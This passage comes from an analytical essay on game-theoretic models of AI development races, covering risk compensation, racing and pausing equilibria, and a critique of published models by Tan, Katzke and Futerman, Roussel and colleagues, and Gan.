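If the firms were pacing, the lower hazard removes the equilibrium that kept them safe, so they race, and the probability of disaster by date 2 rises from zero to 55 per cent. The firms' payoffs rise slightly, from 0.400 to 0.417, because faster growth in profits just outweighs the risk of losing everything. If the firms were already racing, the lower hazard reduces the probability of disaster from 83 to 55 per cent.

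Faster safety progress works differently because it makes pacing more attractive. A firm that paces now grows at a speed of 0.6 instead of 0.5, so it has less to gain by going at full speed. Both cutoffs fall, which puts the hazard of 0.9 above the upper one, so the racing profile is no longer a Markov-perfect equilibrium. For two firms that were already pacing, the payoff again rises from 0.400 to 0.417, so the two improvements are equally profitable. Profit therefore gives these firms no reason to fund research into the safer improvement, even though it leaves the risk at zero and the other leads to a 55 per cent probability of disaster by date 2.

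Faster progress helps firms less if they are already racing. With a constant hazard, it has no direct effect on their risk, which remains at 83 per cent, and two level firms can still keep racing in a Nash equilibrium. But it makes a return to safety easier. Two firms above the threshold will pause and wait for it to reach them from a distance of up to 0.091, instead of 0.062, because it arrives sooner and pacing is worth more once it does.

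When the hazard rises with distance, faster progress also makes the race itself less dangerous, which partly offsets its advantage. The hazard schedule with a slope of 6.41 also has an effective hazard of 0.9 at the starting values. Under this schedule, raising g to 0.6 lowers the effective hazard to about 0.77, just below the new upper cutoff of 0.8, so racing remains an equilibrium. By g = 0.7, racing is no longer an equilibrium because the effective hazard of 0.62 exceeds the cutoff of 0.6.

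Fudenberg and Koh prove that, as long as the hazard does not rise at an increasing rate, faster safety progress can only widen the range in which pacing is an equilibrium and narrow the range in which racing is. But they also show that racing can remain an equilibrium however fast safety advances. With a slope of 3.5, for instance, racing and pacing both remain equilibria even as the speed of safety progress, g, approaches the firms' maximum speed.

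A much smaller cut in the hazard can end pacing if firms learn of each other's progress late. With a deployment lag of 0.5, pacing requires a hazard of at least 0.87, so reducing the hazard from 0.9 to 0.8 would be enough to make a secret race worthwhile.

### When improvements lower the risk after all

A large enough safety improvement can overcome risk compensation when developers run out of ways to take more risk. Modeling Cooperation describes a performance boundary, beyond which further gains are prohibitively expensive. Small safety improvements may only bring developers closer to this boundary, but once they reach it, further improvements make the outcome safer. Aviation seems to have followed this course. If aircraft still crashed as often as the first prototypes did, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes in total. Once flying had become common, further safety work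 made each flight much less likely to crash.

The risk from the single laboratory with k = 10 shows the same rise and fall as safety work increases, if its capability C can't exceed 10. With 10 units of safety work, the laboratory deploys nothing. With 20, it chooses C = 10, at a risk of 39 per cent. More safety work then has its full direct effect, because C can't rise any further. The risk falls to 22 per cent with 40 units and to 5 per cent with 200. Without the limit, the risk with 40 units would be 53 per cent.

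The improvement needed depends on how much risk remained under restraint. In the tie between two states, danger must fall below 8.3 per cent for the outcome to be better than if both used the weaker version. In the two-developer game and in Fudenberg and Koh's race from the threshold, restraint carries no risk, so racing can be as safe only if the danger is removed entirely. The claim that large improvements always help is therefore true only when the alternative is a race or restraint that leaves some risk.

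Modeling Cooperation considers a rise in total risk highly unlikely in practice. In the model behind its app, total risk rises only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular rule determines who wins the competition. That is a good reason not to expect smooth adjustment to raise total risk in that model. But the objection does not apply to the two-developer game or the tie between states, where risk rises because a safer equilibrium is lost.

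#### If nobody was holding back

A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* raised the more basic objection that AI developers were not holding back much for safety and perhaps never would, in which case safety work is simply good. The essay's author agreed that there was little restraint at the time but thought this could well change. Fudenberg and Koh note that by September 2026 the heads of several AI firms were publicly supporting a slower pace. If they act on this, risk compensation becomes a more serious concern than it was when the comment appeared.

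The commenter also pointed out that much technical safety work shows people how large the risks are. If developers disagree widely about the danger, the most optimistic one may press ahead while the others hold back. Research that brings their estimates closer together could prevent this, even if it also makes the technology somewhat safer.

In Gan's race scenario, three laboratories each spend 5 per cent of their computing power on safety research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Requiring each to spend 25 per cent would make safety knowledge grow about 1.6 times as fast and reduce the probability to 53.6 per cent. That is a large benefit, but a common limit on the speed of research, set at the level that best serves the laboratories together, would reduce the probability to 4.1 per cent.

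These possibilities make it hard to decide whether to publish a safety discovery. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share results until they can reduce the danger substantially, but whether waiting helps depends on which version of the technology the states are already using. In the tie with an enmity of 0.3, withholding an improvement from 30 to 20 per cent would keep total risk at 8.7 per cent if the states were using the weaker version. If they were already using the most capable one, the risk would stay at 31.5 per cent instead of falling to 21.

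#### Counting the benefits

A rise in total risk is also not always bad, because people get no benefit from a technology they consider too dangerous to use. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes a "dangerous valley", in which an AI system is safe enough that its developer will deploy it but not safe enough for deployment to benefit society. The valley exists because the developer ignores some of the harm that a failure would do to others.

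In the two-developer game, suppose that a successful race brings the rest of society a benefit of 1, a disaster brings it a loss of 10, and it gets nothing if both developers hold back. The race then benefits society only if total risk is below 1/11, or about 9 per cent, which requires p to be below about 0.047. With L = 1, the developers may start to race once p falls below 0.333, and are certain to race once it falls below 0.25. In the valley between these levels and 0.047, society would be better off without the race, although once the race has begun, each further fall in p reduces society's expected loss.

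If a disaster would harm society only as much as a success would benefit it, the race is worthwhile at any total risk below 50 per cent. Cutting p from 0.35 to 0.20 would then raise society's expected payoff from zero to 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, even though it makes a disaster possible. The two developers would still be worse off.

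## When greater danger does not stop the race

With L = 1, neither developer in the two-developer game races if p is above 0.333. But this result depends on the assumptions that a second racer adds its own risk, that losing is much less bad than a disaster, and that both developers know p and bear their whole loss. If any of these assumptions is wrong, racing can remain an equilibrium when the danger is much greater.

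### When a second racer adds little risk

Suppose both developers use the same design and share its flaws, so that a second racer adds no risk. Mutual racing is then an equilibrium at every p below 1, however large L is, just as it is when only the winner's system can cause a disaster. At p = 0.9, for example, a developer facing a racing rival has an expected payoff of −0.85 if it races and −0.9 if it holds back, even though each would get 0.5 if both held back.

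Real attempts probably have some flaws in common and some of their own. Let θp be the probability that A's attempt causes a disaster when B's attempt has gone well. In the original game θ is 1, and if the developers share every flaw it is 0. Against a racing rival, racing is at least as good as holding back when

(1 − θp)/2 ≥ θpL, which simplifies to p ≤ 1/(θ(1 + 2L)).

With L = 1, the cutoff is 0.667 when θ is 0.5, and there is no cutoff when θ is below one third. A larger loss can restore the cutoff. If θ is 0.1, racing is an equilibrium at every level of danger when L = 1, but only up to 0.476 when L = 10. The size of the loss therefore affects the racing equilibrium unless a second racer adds no risk.

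### When losing is costly

Now let each racer add its own risk again, but give the loser −E instead of 0. If both developers hold back, each expects (1 − E)/2, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

p ≥ (1 + E)/(2 + 2L).

If B races successfully, A gets −E by holding back and (1 − p)(1 − E)/2 − pL by racing. Mutual racing is therefore an equilibrium when

p ≤ (1 + E)/(1 + 2L − E).

With L = 1 and E = 0.5, the cutoffs rise from 0.25 and 0.333 to 0.375 and 0.6. At p = 0.35, where restraint used to be the only equilibrium, racing is now the only one, and total risk rises from zero to 58 per cent. When losing is as bad as a disaster (E = L), the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 for any L. A developer that holds back while its rival succeeds is then no better off than it would be after a disaster.

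These are the original cutoffs with L replaced by (L − E)/(1 + E), so greater enmity again works like a lower L.

The lower cutoff also depends on what happens when both developers hold back. In this game, one of them still wins safely, so each still risks defeat. If instead nobody builds the technology and both get 0, a lone racer gains only if p is below 1/(1 + L). That threshold doesn't depend on E, so enmity raises only the upper cutoff.

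### When developers disagree or do not bear the whole loss

Greater danger ends the race only if the more optimistic developer recognises it. Suppose A thinks p is 0.2, B thinks it is 0.3, and each knows the other's opinion. With L = 1 and E = 0, A races whatever B does. B would hold back if A did, but since A races, B races too. If p is really 0.5, the total risk with both racing is 75 per cent. If B thought p was 0.4, it would hold back and A would race alone, at a risk of 50 per cent.

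Developers may also know the danger but bear only part of the harm. If each bears only a quarter of the loss, it behaves as if L were 0.25. An article in *Time* makes a related point about the prize, arguing that most people may not care much whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors who want fame and fortune might care a great deal.

| Assumption (L = 1) | Restraint is an equilibrium from | Racing is an equilibrium up to |
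|---|---|---|
| Original game | 0.25 | 0.333 |
| Second racer adds half as much risk (θ = 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.667 |
| Second racer adds no risk | 0.25 | 1 |
| Losing costs 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.6 |
| Losing costs as much as a disaster | 0.5 | 1 |
| Each developer bears a quarter of its loss | 0.4 | 0.667 |

In every row, restraint is an equilibrium from p = 0.5 at the latest. With these changes, danger may no longer rule out the race, but it still makes restraint possible. Much of the published disagreement comes from treating these two effects as one.

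### The "suicide region"

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a larger catastrophe does nothing to deter a race. Two players compete to deploy AGI first. The technology has a value V, which changes over time, and costs I to deploy. Deployment is safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it goes wrong, each player loses D. The player that deploys first is the leader, and the other, the follower, gets a share S of the value. Their expected payoffs are

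leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same for both, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better once V exceeds the preemption threshold,

V_P = I/((1 − 2S)π).

But the leader expects to gain from deployment only if V exceeds the survival threshold,

V_S = (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π).

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region. In this range, a player deploys at an expected loss because it would lose more if its rival deployed first. According to an article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the United States and China are in such a region, where each knows the technology is unsafe but is more afraid that the other will get it first.

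When I = 1, π = 0.8 and S = 0, the preemption threshold is 1.25. The survival threshold is 3.75 when D = 10 and 6.25 when D = 20, so the region between the two thresholds is twice as wide when D = 20. Tan concludes that greater catastrophic risk enlarges the set of conditions under which rational players deploy at a loss.

In both cases, however, the players deploy when V reaches 1.25, and the total risk is 20 per cent. The higher D changes only the expected payoff from deploying. If V is 5, that payoff is 1 when D = 10 and −1 when D = 20, so deployment at the higher D falls in the suicide region. Tan acknowledges that D does not change the preemption threshold. In the model, therefore, a worse catastrophe neither slows the race nor speeds it up.

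D is also the severity of a catastrophe, not its probability. Danger in Tan's model is the probability, 1 − π, and it does affect behavior, because a player is less willing to pay I for a technology that is less likely to work. If π falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the preemption threshold rises from 1.25 to 2.

The following calculation, which is not in Tan's paper, shows how this delay affects total risk. Suppose V starts equal to I and grows steadily at 10 per cent a year. In Tan's formula, π is 1 − exp(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is the rate at which researchers learn. With λ = 0.2 and S = 0, the players deploy after 4.8 years, at a risk of 38 per cent. If λ were 0.1 and they still deployed after 4.8 years, the risk would be 62 per cent. Instead they wait 6.9 years, and the risk is 50 per cent. The adjustment effect offsets half of the direct effect, whatever the value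 of D.

### What happens if nobody deploys

Tan's preemption threshold compares leading with following, which presupposes that someone is about to deploy. If nobody deploys, both players get 0. Suppose each player chooses once whether to deploy or wait, V is 5, and each is equally likely to be first if both try to deploy.

| | D = 10 | D = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0 | 0 |
| Deploy while the rival waits | 1 | −1 |
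| Both try to deploy | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Wait while the rival deploys | −2 | −4 |

When D = 10, a player does better to deploy whatever its rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When D = 20, a player does better to wait if its rival waits and to deploy if its rival deploys, so the game is a stag hunt. In this single-choice game, the suicide region is a coexistence region, where mutual restraint and racing are both equilibria. It widens as D rises because mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium in more cases, while racing remains an equilibrium.

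Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence supports this reading. Tan assumes that a state which does not strike first in a nuclear standoff survives, so waiting is worth 0. The threshold for a first strike is then (I + (1 − π)D)/π, which rises with the severity of war. This is the same formula as the survival threshold with S = 0. Severity deters a first strike but not deployment in a technology race because Tan expects a nuclear rival to hold back and a rival in the race to deploy.

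Tan defends that expectation in a discussion of Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. According to Tan, they find that cooperation can be stable when the cost of losing control of AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that they model the choice before a race begins, whereas in a race already under way each player should expect its rival to accelerate. That may be a good forecast, but it assumes a particular equilibrium, which the payoffs alone do not imply.

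A race over time provides a better argument for Tan's conclusion. As safety research advances, the survival threshold falls, and deployment may eventually become worthwhile. A player who expects its rival to deploy at that point gains by deploying slightly earlier. The rival then has a reason to deploy earlier still, and repeating this reasoning moves deployment back to the preemption threshold. The players can avoid this if they expect deployment never to become worthwhile, or if they agree in advance how to share the prize once it does.

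### Liability, prize-sharing and warning shots

A planner who counted both players' losses would deploy only when V exceeded (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π, which is 6.25 in the example with D = 10. Tan considers a liability that does not cancel out because only the leader pays it. With S = 0, a liability of 2D raises the preemption threshold to the planner's. Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin as collateral, but notes that smaller sums would also delay deployment.

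The collateral may not need to be so large. In Tan's description, a player forfeits it by deploying without a safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. In the formula, however, the player loses it only if deployment goes wrong, which is 20 per cent likely in the example. If the forfeit were certain, collateral of 4 would delay an uncertified deployment as much as Tan's 20.

Prize-sharing works by making it less bad to come second. The share that moves the preemption threshold up to the planner's is

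S* = (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D),

or 40 per cent in the example. When V reaches 6.25, both players then expect 0. Under the liability, by contrast, both expect −2 at that point, and the leader still deploys at a loss because following is just as bad. Liability delays the deployment, but sharing also removes the fear that drives it.

Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that shows how bad a larger one could be, would not slow the race unless it led to measures of this kind. If the players learn only that D is higher than they thought, the preemption threshold stays the same. If they learn that π is lower, the threshold rises and they wait longer. An actual accident would probably teach them something about both.

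A warning shot can even speed up the race if each player trusts itself more than its rival. Suppose a player puts its own probability of safe deployment at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.75. It believes that deploying first reduces the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, and this reduction is worth more when D is larger. Its preemption threshold falls from 0.625 when D = 10 to zero when D = 20. This is the only case in Tan's model where a more severe catastrophe makes players behave worse. It requires that the players disagree about who is safer and that the first deployment prevents the second.

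### Why self-interest might favour restraint

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two premises held by people who want the United States to race for superintelligence, an AI system far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and the second is that states act rationally to survive. They argue that if both are true, a race is so dangerous to the states in it that each should prefer mutual restraint.

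The dangers they describe affect different parameters of the two-developer game. Progress fast enough to give one state a decisive advantage would leave little time to learn how to control the system, so p would be high. The few people in control of the system could also dominate their own country, which would make victory worth less. If victory were worth only 0.5 and L stayed at 1, the cutoffs would fall to 0.167 and 0.2.

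A state that sees its rival about to win may also attack before the project is finished. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race could make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war. But Katzke and Futerman note that a state has less reason to attack if it thinks it can win the race itself. The threat of war therefore mainly discourages a state from racing alone. It makes restraint easier to sustain but gives two closely matched racers little reason to stop.

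One of their examples shows how a rational state might race despite the danger. In this example, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control. It also believes that if it does not build, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, leading to either a loss of control or Chinese dominance. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. Here E = L, and a state sure that its rival would succeed would race at any p below 1. The 20 per cent is fixed in the example, but if a treaty reduced it to 5 per cent, the same state would hold back.

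Katzke and Futerman therefore see the race as a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. Their example gives each state a payoff of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 11 per cent likely to do the same. They argue that verification can be enough even when it is far from perfect, and that states need less trust when the gap between the payoffs for mutual restraint and mutual racing is wider.

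That last step does not follow, because the trust needed also depends on how bad it is to hold back alone. If the payoff for holding back alone were −10 instead of 0, a state would have to be 58 per cent confident that its rival would also hold back, although the gap between the two equilibria would be the same. On Katzke and Futerman's own premises, falling under a rival's complete control is among the worst things that can happen to a state.

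### A model of a moratorium

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also vary the severity of a shared catastrophe, but they reach almost the opposite conclusion to Tan's. In their model, two states each choose whether to race for superintelligence or pause. If the winner raced, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, but if it paused, there is none. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a catastrophe −C.

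When one level state pauses and the other races, the pausing state wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(0.15/σ)),

where σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to develop superintelligence. At σ = 0.1, this probability is 18 per cent. By pausing alone, a state therefore lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15 to 12.3 per cent. Tan's follower cannot reduce the risk at all. This small reduction is enough to outweigh the prize if C is large, and the table shows how large C has to be when W = 1.

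| Uncertainty σ | Chance that a pausing state beats a racing one | Pausing is an equilibrium from | Racing is an equilibrium up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | C = 2.2 | C = 53 |
| 0.1 | 18% | C = 1.6 | C = 8.9 |
| 0.2 | 32% | C = 0.8 | C = 2.2 |

As σ approaches zero, a level state that pauses alone is certain to lose, and racing becomes an equilibrium at every C, as in Tan's model. A smaller advantage for the winner makes restraint easier to sustain. If W is 0.7 and σ is 0.1, the two cutoffs fall to 0.8 and 5.9.

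If one state is clearly ahead, the two may choose differently. With a capability lead of 0.2, σ = 0.1, W = 1 and C = 3, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because it would probably lose otherwise. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "subversion". The laggard wins about 38 per cent of the time, so the total risk is just under 6 per cent.

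Greater danger has a less certain effect in this model than greater severity, because a state that takes more risk also moves faster. If the risk from racing doubles to 30 per cent at σ = 0.1, racing between level states remains an equilibrium up to C = 21 instead of 8.9, because a state that pauses is so unlikely to win that its pause averts very little risk. If the risk doubled but racing were no faster than before, the cutoff would fall to 3.1. At C = 5, for example, pausing would then be the only equilibrium.

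Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly believe that losing control would be costly. They point to open letters from researchers, new government safety institutes and a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity. This evidence shows concern, but not whether governments put C nearer to 2 or to 10. In the main example, a moratorium depends on trust when C is 2, while each state would choose one on its own when C is 10.

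### The dispute over the prisoner's dilemma

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* responds to two writers who think that restraint is hopeless. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that any arms-control agreement would be unstable in a close race because breaking out would be too easy and too tempting. Hunter Ash argues that nuclear deterrence has no parallel in AI. A state can build nuclear weapons without using them, but building a superintelligence already amounts to using it, and a state that held back cannot retaliate once its rival has succeeded. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is well above 50 per cent.

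The essay's response is that the cutoff for mutual restraint can be 10 per cent or lower and does not depend on the cost of losing. That cost is irrelevant in the essay's model because nobody loses if nobody builds, but it would matter under an agreement to develop the technology slowly, which would still leave one side behind.

Ash, however, worries mainly about a rival that builds in secret, and the essay's model supports him on this point. In the model, a state that expects its rival to build should build too, at any level of danger short of certain catastrophe. Ash is describing this case, while the essay describes what a state should do if it expects its rival to refrain. The essay accepts that verification and assurance are the hard part of an agreement, which is also Aschenbrenner's concern.

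Racing is an equilibrium in both games, so the fact that developers are racing does not settle the dispute. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish competitor, although the competitors say they are in a race.

A commenter under the essay questions its assumption that doom is much worse than winning is good. The commenter suggests that building superintelligence quickly could let an individual leader live more or less for ever instead of dying of old age. The essay's author replies that government decision-makers mostly ignore this possibility, but that the heads of AI laboratories may well consider it. If a laboratory head thought doom only half as bad as winning is good, mutual restraint would not be an equilibrium until the probability of doom reached 67 per cent.

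## Lessons for comparative statics

In the models described so far, greater danger can raise total risk, lower it or leave it unchanged. The same ambiguity arises in many other games with several equilibria. Economists have general results about how a parameter moves the whole set of equilibria, but these results often determine only the direction in which players' behaviour changes, not whether total risk rises or falls.

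### When racing encourages racing

The two-developer game is a game of strategic complements, since racing becomes more attractive if the rival races. Let G be what a developer gains by racing instead of holding back when its rival races with probability q. Then

G = 1/2 − p(1 + L) + q(L + 1/2)p².

The first two terms are the gain against a rival that holds back, and the last is the amount that a rival's racing adds.

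Greater danger makes racing less attractive. Against a rival that holds back, G falls steadily as p rises. Against a racing rival, G falls until p reaches (1 + L)/(1 + 2L) (0.667 when L = 1), then rises slightly because the rival will probably ruin both developers anyway, but it stays below zero until disaster is certain.

Donald Topkis proved that if raising a parameter increases the gain from choosing a higher action, the best action rises or stays the same. Milgrom and Roberts (1990) extended this result to games in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*. They assume that a player's gain from a higher action never falls when its rivals choose higher actions or when the parameter rises. The game then has a highest and a lowest equilibrium, and neither falls as the parameter rises.

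To see why, we can rank racing above restraint and start with both developers racing, each repeatedly switching to its best reply. If one developer switches to restraint, racing becomes less attractive to the other, so choices can only move down, and they stop at the highest equilibrium. When danger rises, each best reply moves down or stays the same, so the process stops at the same equilibrium or a lower one. If both developers start with restraint, the same process leads to the lowest equilibrium.

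With L = 1, the lowest equilibrium changes from racing to restraint at p = 0.25 and the highest at p = 0.333. The small rise in G above p = 0.667 violates the condition that Milgrom and Roberts place on the parameter, but neither equilibrium changes back to racing as danger rises further. Vives and Vravosinos, in their survey *Strategic complementarity in games* (2024), describe a weaker condition, due to Milgrom and Chris Shannon (1994), that concerns only the sign of the gain. Here it requires that if racing brings no gain at one level of danger, it brings none at any higher level.

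Milgrom and Roberts include arms races and some patent races among these games, but whether a race qualifies can depend on how the modeller defines the choices. Their arms race qualifies when each state chooses its stock of weapons in each period, but not when it chooses how many weapons to add.

The theory predicts less when one player's speed discourages the other from going fast. With two players, a modeller can restore the structure the theory needs by reversing the ranking of one player's choices, so that "higher" means faster for A and slower for B. The theory then still proves that an equilibrium exists. But greater danger pushes both players to slow down, which is now a lower choice for A and a higher one for B, so the theorem no longer predicts how a change in danger moves the equilibria.

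### Behaviour and total risk

In the two-developer game, greater danger never moves the highest or lowest equilibrium towards racing. Yet as the danger p increases, total risk climbs to 55.6 per cent in the highest equilibrium and 43.75 per cent in the lowest before dropping to zero. The theorem covers only the developers' choices, while p also changes the probability of disaster directly.

The effect of lower enmity, which corresponds to a larger L, is easier to predict than the effect of lower danger. A larger L makes racing less attractive but does not change how likely a given pair of choices is to cause a disaster, so total risk cannot rise in either the highest or the lowest equilibrium. At p = 0.3, racing is the only equilibrium when L is below 0.667, both racing and restraint are equilibria when L is between 0.667 and 1.167, and restraint is the only equilibrium when L is above 1.167.

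Milgrom and Roberts prove that every equilibrium, including those in which players randomise, lies between the highest and lowest equilibria, and that many kinds of learning eventually lead players into the same range. At p = 0.35, the highest and lowest equilibria coincide, so such learning always ends in restraint. At p = 0.3, one is restraint and the other is racing, so the result rules out no outcome. Milgrom and Roberts acknowledge that the range can be this wide.

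### The equilibrium that moves the wrong way

In the mixed equilibrium of the coexistence region, each developer races with a probability equal to the critical belief, so G is zero and both are indifferent. That probability rises quickly with danger:

| Danger p (L = 1) | Probability that each races | Total risk in the mixed equilibrium | Total risk if both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
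| 0.28 | 51% | 27% | 48% |
| 0.30 | 74% | 40% | 51% |
| 0.32 | 91% | 50% | 54% |

In this equilibrium, each developer must be indifferent between racing and not racing. Greater danger makes racing less attractive, so the rival has to race more often to keep a developer indifferent. Someone who relied on this equilibrium would conclude that developers race more often when the technology is more dangerous, but the probability of racing rises only because of this indifference condition.

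Paul Samuelson's correspondence principle gives a reason to distrust this prediction. Samuelson introduced the principle in the early 1940s, and according to Evans and Honkapohja (2003) it became a standard tool of economics in the 1950s and 1960s. The idea is that if an equilibrium is stable, its stability can reveal which way it moves when a parameter changes. In the two-developer game, G stays at zero along the mixed equilibrium, so

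dq/dp = −(∂G/∂p)/(∂G/∂q).

Suppose that developers race more often when G is positive and less often when it is negative. An equilibrium with G = 0 is then stable only if ∂G/∂q is negative, so that an accidental rise in q makes racing unprofitable and q falls back. Greater danger lowers G, so it would lower q at a stable equilibrium. But the developers' choices are strategic complements, so ∂G/∂q is positive. The mixed equilibrium is therefore unstable, and greater danger raises q there. At p = 0.3, ∂G/∂p is −1.33 and ∂G/∂q is 0.135, so each additional percentage point of danger raises the equilibrium value of q by about 10 points.

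#### What happens when beliefs are slightly wrong

Echenique and Edlin (2004), in *Mixed equilibria are unstable in games of strategic complements*, prove this instability for a wide range of learning processes. They assume that players choose their best reply to what they currently expect, and that players do not lower their expectations after seeing choices at least as high as the highest they thought possible.

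Suppose that at p = 0.30 each developer estimates how likely its rival is to race from the rival's choices in 100 past rounds. Racing is the better choice if that probability is above 74.1 per cent. If each has seen its rival race 75 times, both race in the next round, which raises their estimates further. After another 100 rounds, each has seen its rival race in 87.5 per cent of all 200 rounds. If each has instead seen its rival race in 73 of the first 100 rounds, both hold back, and the figure falls to 36.5 per cent. The two cases lead to opposite equilibria, although they initially differ by two rounds in a hundred.

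Suppose that danger rises from 0.26 to 0.30 while each developer thinks its rival is 20 per cent likely to race. In the new mixed equilibrium, each developer would race 74 per cent of the time. But a developer that expects only a 20 per cent chance of its rival racing does better to hold back, so racing stops, whereas the mixed equilibrium predicts that it increases.

*Comparative Statics by Adaptive Dynamics and the Correspondence Principle* (Echenique, 2002) extends Samuelson's idea to games of strategic complements in general. When a change in a parameter makes higher choices more attractive, learning leads players to higher choices. If a rule for selecting equilibria predicts lower choices instead, the equilibria it selects must be unstable.

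Vives and Vravosinos state this result only for rules whose predictions change continuously with the parameter. A rule that selected restraint at p = 0.26 and racing at p = 0.30 would jump between two stable equilibria, so the result would not exclude it. Excluding it requires considering how the developers would get from one equilibrium to the other. If both hold back at 0.26, each has even more reason to do so at 0.30, so greater danger alone cannot start a race.

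The mixed equilibrium deserves more attention when it is the only equilibrium. This can happen, for example, when the leader wants to race only if the laggard races, while the laggard wants to race only if the leader does not. Echenique and Edlin's result does not apply to such games, and some learning processes do lead to the mixed equilibrium in them.

In the other case, circumstances that rivals cannot see, such as a laboratory's finances, determine what each developer does. Each developer makes a definite choice, but the choice looks random to its rival. Echenique and Edlin show that such an equilibrium is also unstable if the errors in players' beliefs are large enough compared with the influence of these circumstances. If the errors are much smaller, the equilibrium may be stable.

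### Why the order of causes matters

When danger rises from 0.24 to 0.35 in the two-developer game and both developers stop racing, total risk falls by 42.2 percentage points. How much of this fall is due to the change in behaviour depends on whether one counts that change or the rise in danger first.

| Order of counting | Effect of greater danger | Effect of the change in behaviour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
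| Danger first | +15.5 | −57.8 | −42.2 |
| Behaviour first | 0 | −42.2 | −42.2 |
| Average of the two | +7.8 | −50.0 | −42.2 |

Greater danger adds risk only if somebody is racing. If we count the change in behaviour first, nobody is racing when danger rises, so the direct effect is zero. Earlier sections defined the direct and adjustment effects by counting the rise in danger first. That order is a convention, since either order gives an arithmetically correct split of the change in risk.

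#### Two reasons for speed in Gan's model

The same problem arises in explaining why competitors go too fast. Gan models three laboratories through a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory devotes a constant share of its computing power to making its AI more capable. As safety knowledge accumulates, it reduces the hazard at every later stage. Going more slowly gives the laboratories more time to learn but also exposes them to the hazard for longer.

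A laboratory's expected payoff is

exp(−H) × exp(−rT) × (B + Πw).

H is the industry's accumulated hazard, r is the monthly discount rate, and T is the laboratory's arrival date. If no catastrophe happens, the laboratory is worth B, and with probability w it also wins a commercial prize Π. Its odds against a rival depend on the difference between their arrival dates, and a one-year head start multiplies those odds by 2.5.

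The laboratories hurry for two reasons. They are competing for the prize, and each counts only a third of the hazard that would be added if all three had to match its research, which Gan calls the hazard externality. A common rule removes both reasons by setting one research share for all the laboratories to maximise their joint payoff. The table also shows what happens when only one reason is removed. The hurdle is the reduction in accumulated hazard that a laboratory, or the industry under a common rule, requires before it accepts another month of delay.

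| What drives the laboratories | Hurdle per month | Share of computing power for research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and externality | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing both reasons, the contest and the externality, lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, from 75 to 6 per cent. If the contest is removed first, the probability falls from 75 to 12 per cent, so the contest accounts for about 91 per cent of the total reduction. If the externality is removed first, removing the contest then lowers the probability from 33 to 6 per cent, which is about 39 per cent of the total reduction. Gan also reports the average of these two shares, 65 per cent.

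The shares differ so much because each cause strengthens the other. A laboratory that counts only a third of the hazard requires three times as much hazard reduction before it will give up a given private gain. The contest therefore adds 7.5 percentage points to the hurdle when the externality is present and 2.5 when it is not.

A regulator usually needs to know the effect of a particular policy more than a cause's share of the total. Ending the contest lowers the probability of catastrophe by 63 percentage points if nothing else has changed, but by only 27 if each laboratory already has to count all the hazard its research adds. Some policies remove both causes together. If every laboratory immediately published all its findings about capability, none could get ahead and all would share one level of progress, so in Gan's model they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan notes that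 real publication comes with delays, leaves some research private and helps foreign rivals.

#### How far to trust the shares

In this illustrative scenario, the contest was almost bound to explain most of the gap between the hurdles, because Gan fitted the contest's strength to a research share of 50 per cent. The results also depend on the assumed 75 per cent probability of catastrophe at full speed. When Gan refits the model to a 25 per cent probability, the contest accounts for 69 per cent of the gap if removed first and 20 per cent if removed second. On average it accounts for 44 per cent, less than the externality.

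The laboratories in this model also cannot change their research shares during the race or respond to a rival's visible lead, and their spending on safety is fixed. Gan checks numerically that no laboratory would gain by deviating from the shares he reports, but this does not rule out other equilibria.

Such checks are necessary because a solution to the usual equation for an equilibrium need not be an equilibrium. When Gan shortens the takeoff period from 18 to 9 months, he can still choose a contest strength for which a research share of 50 per cent satisfies the equation. But if a laboratory's rivals choose 50 per cent, matching them is worse than choosing any slightly different share. The laboratory would do better by slowing almost to a halt or by racing as fast as possible.

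#### A case where behaviour is harder to predict than risk

Gan also varies how much safety knowledge the laboratories gain each month. More learning makes the technology less dangerous if the laboratories' behaviour stays the same, but their behaviour also changes, and not always in the same direction.

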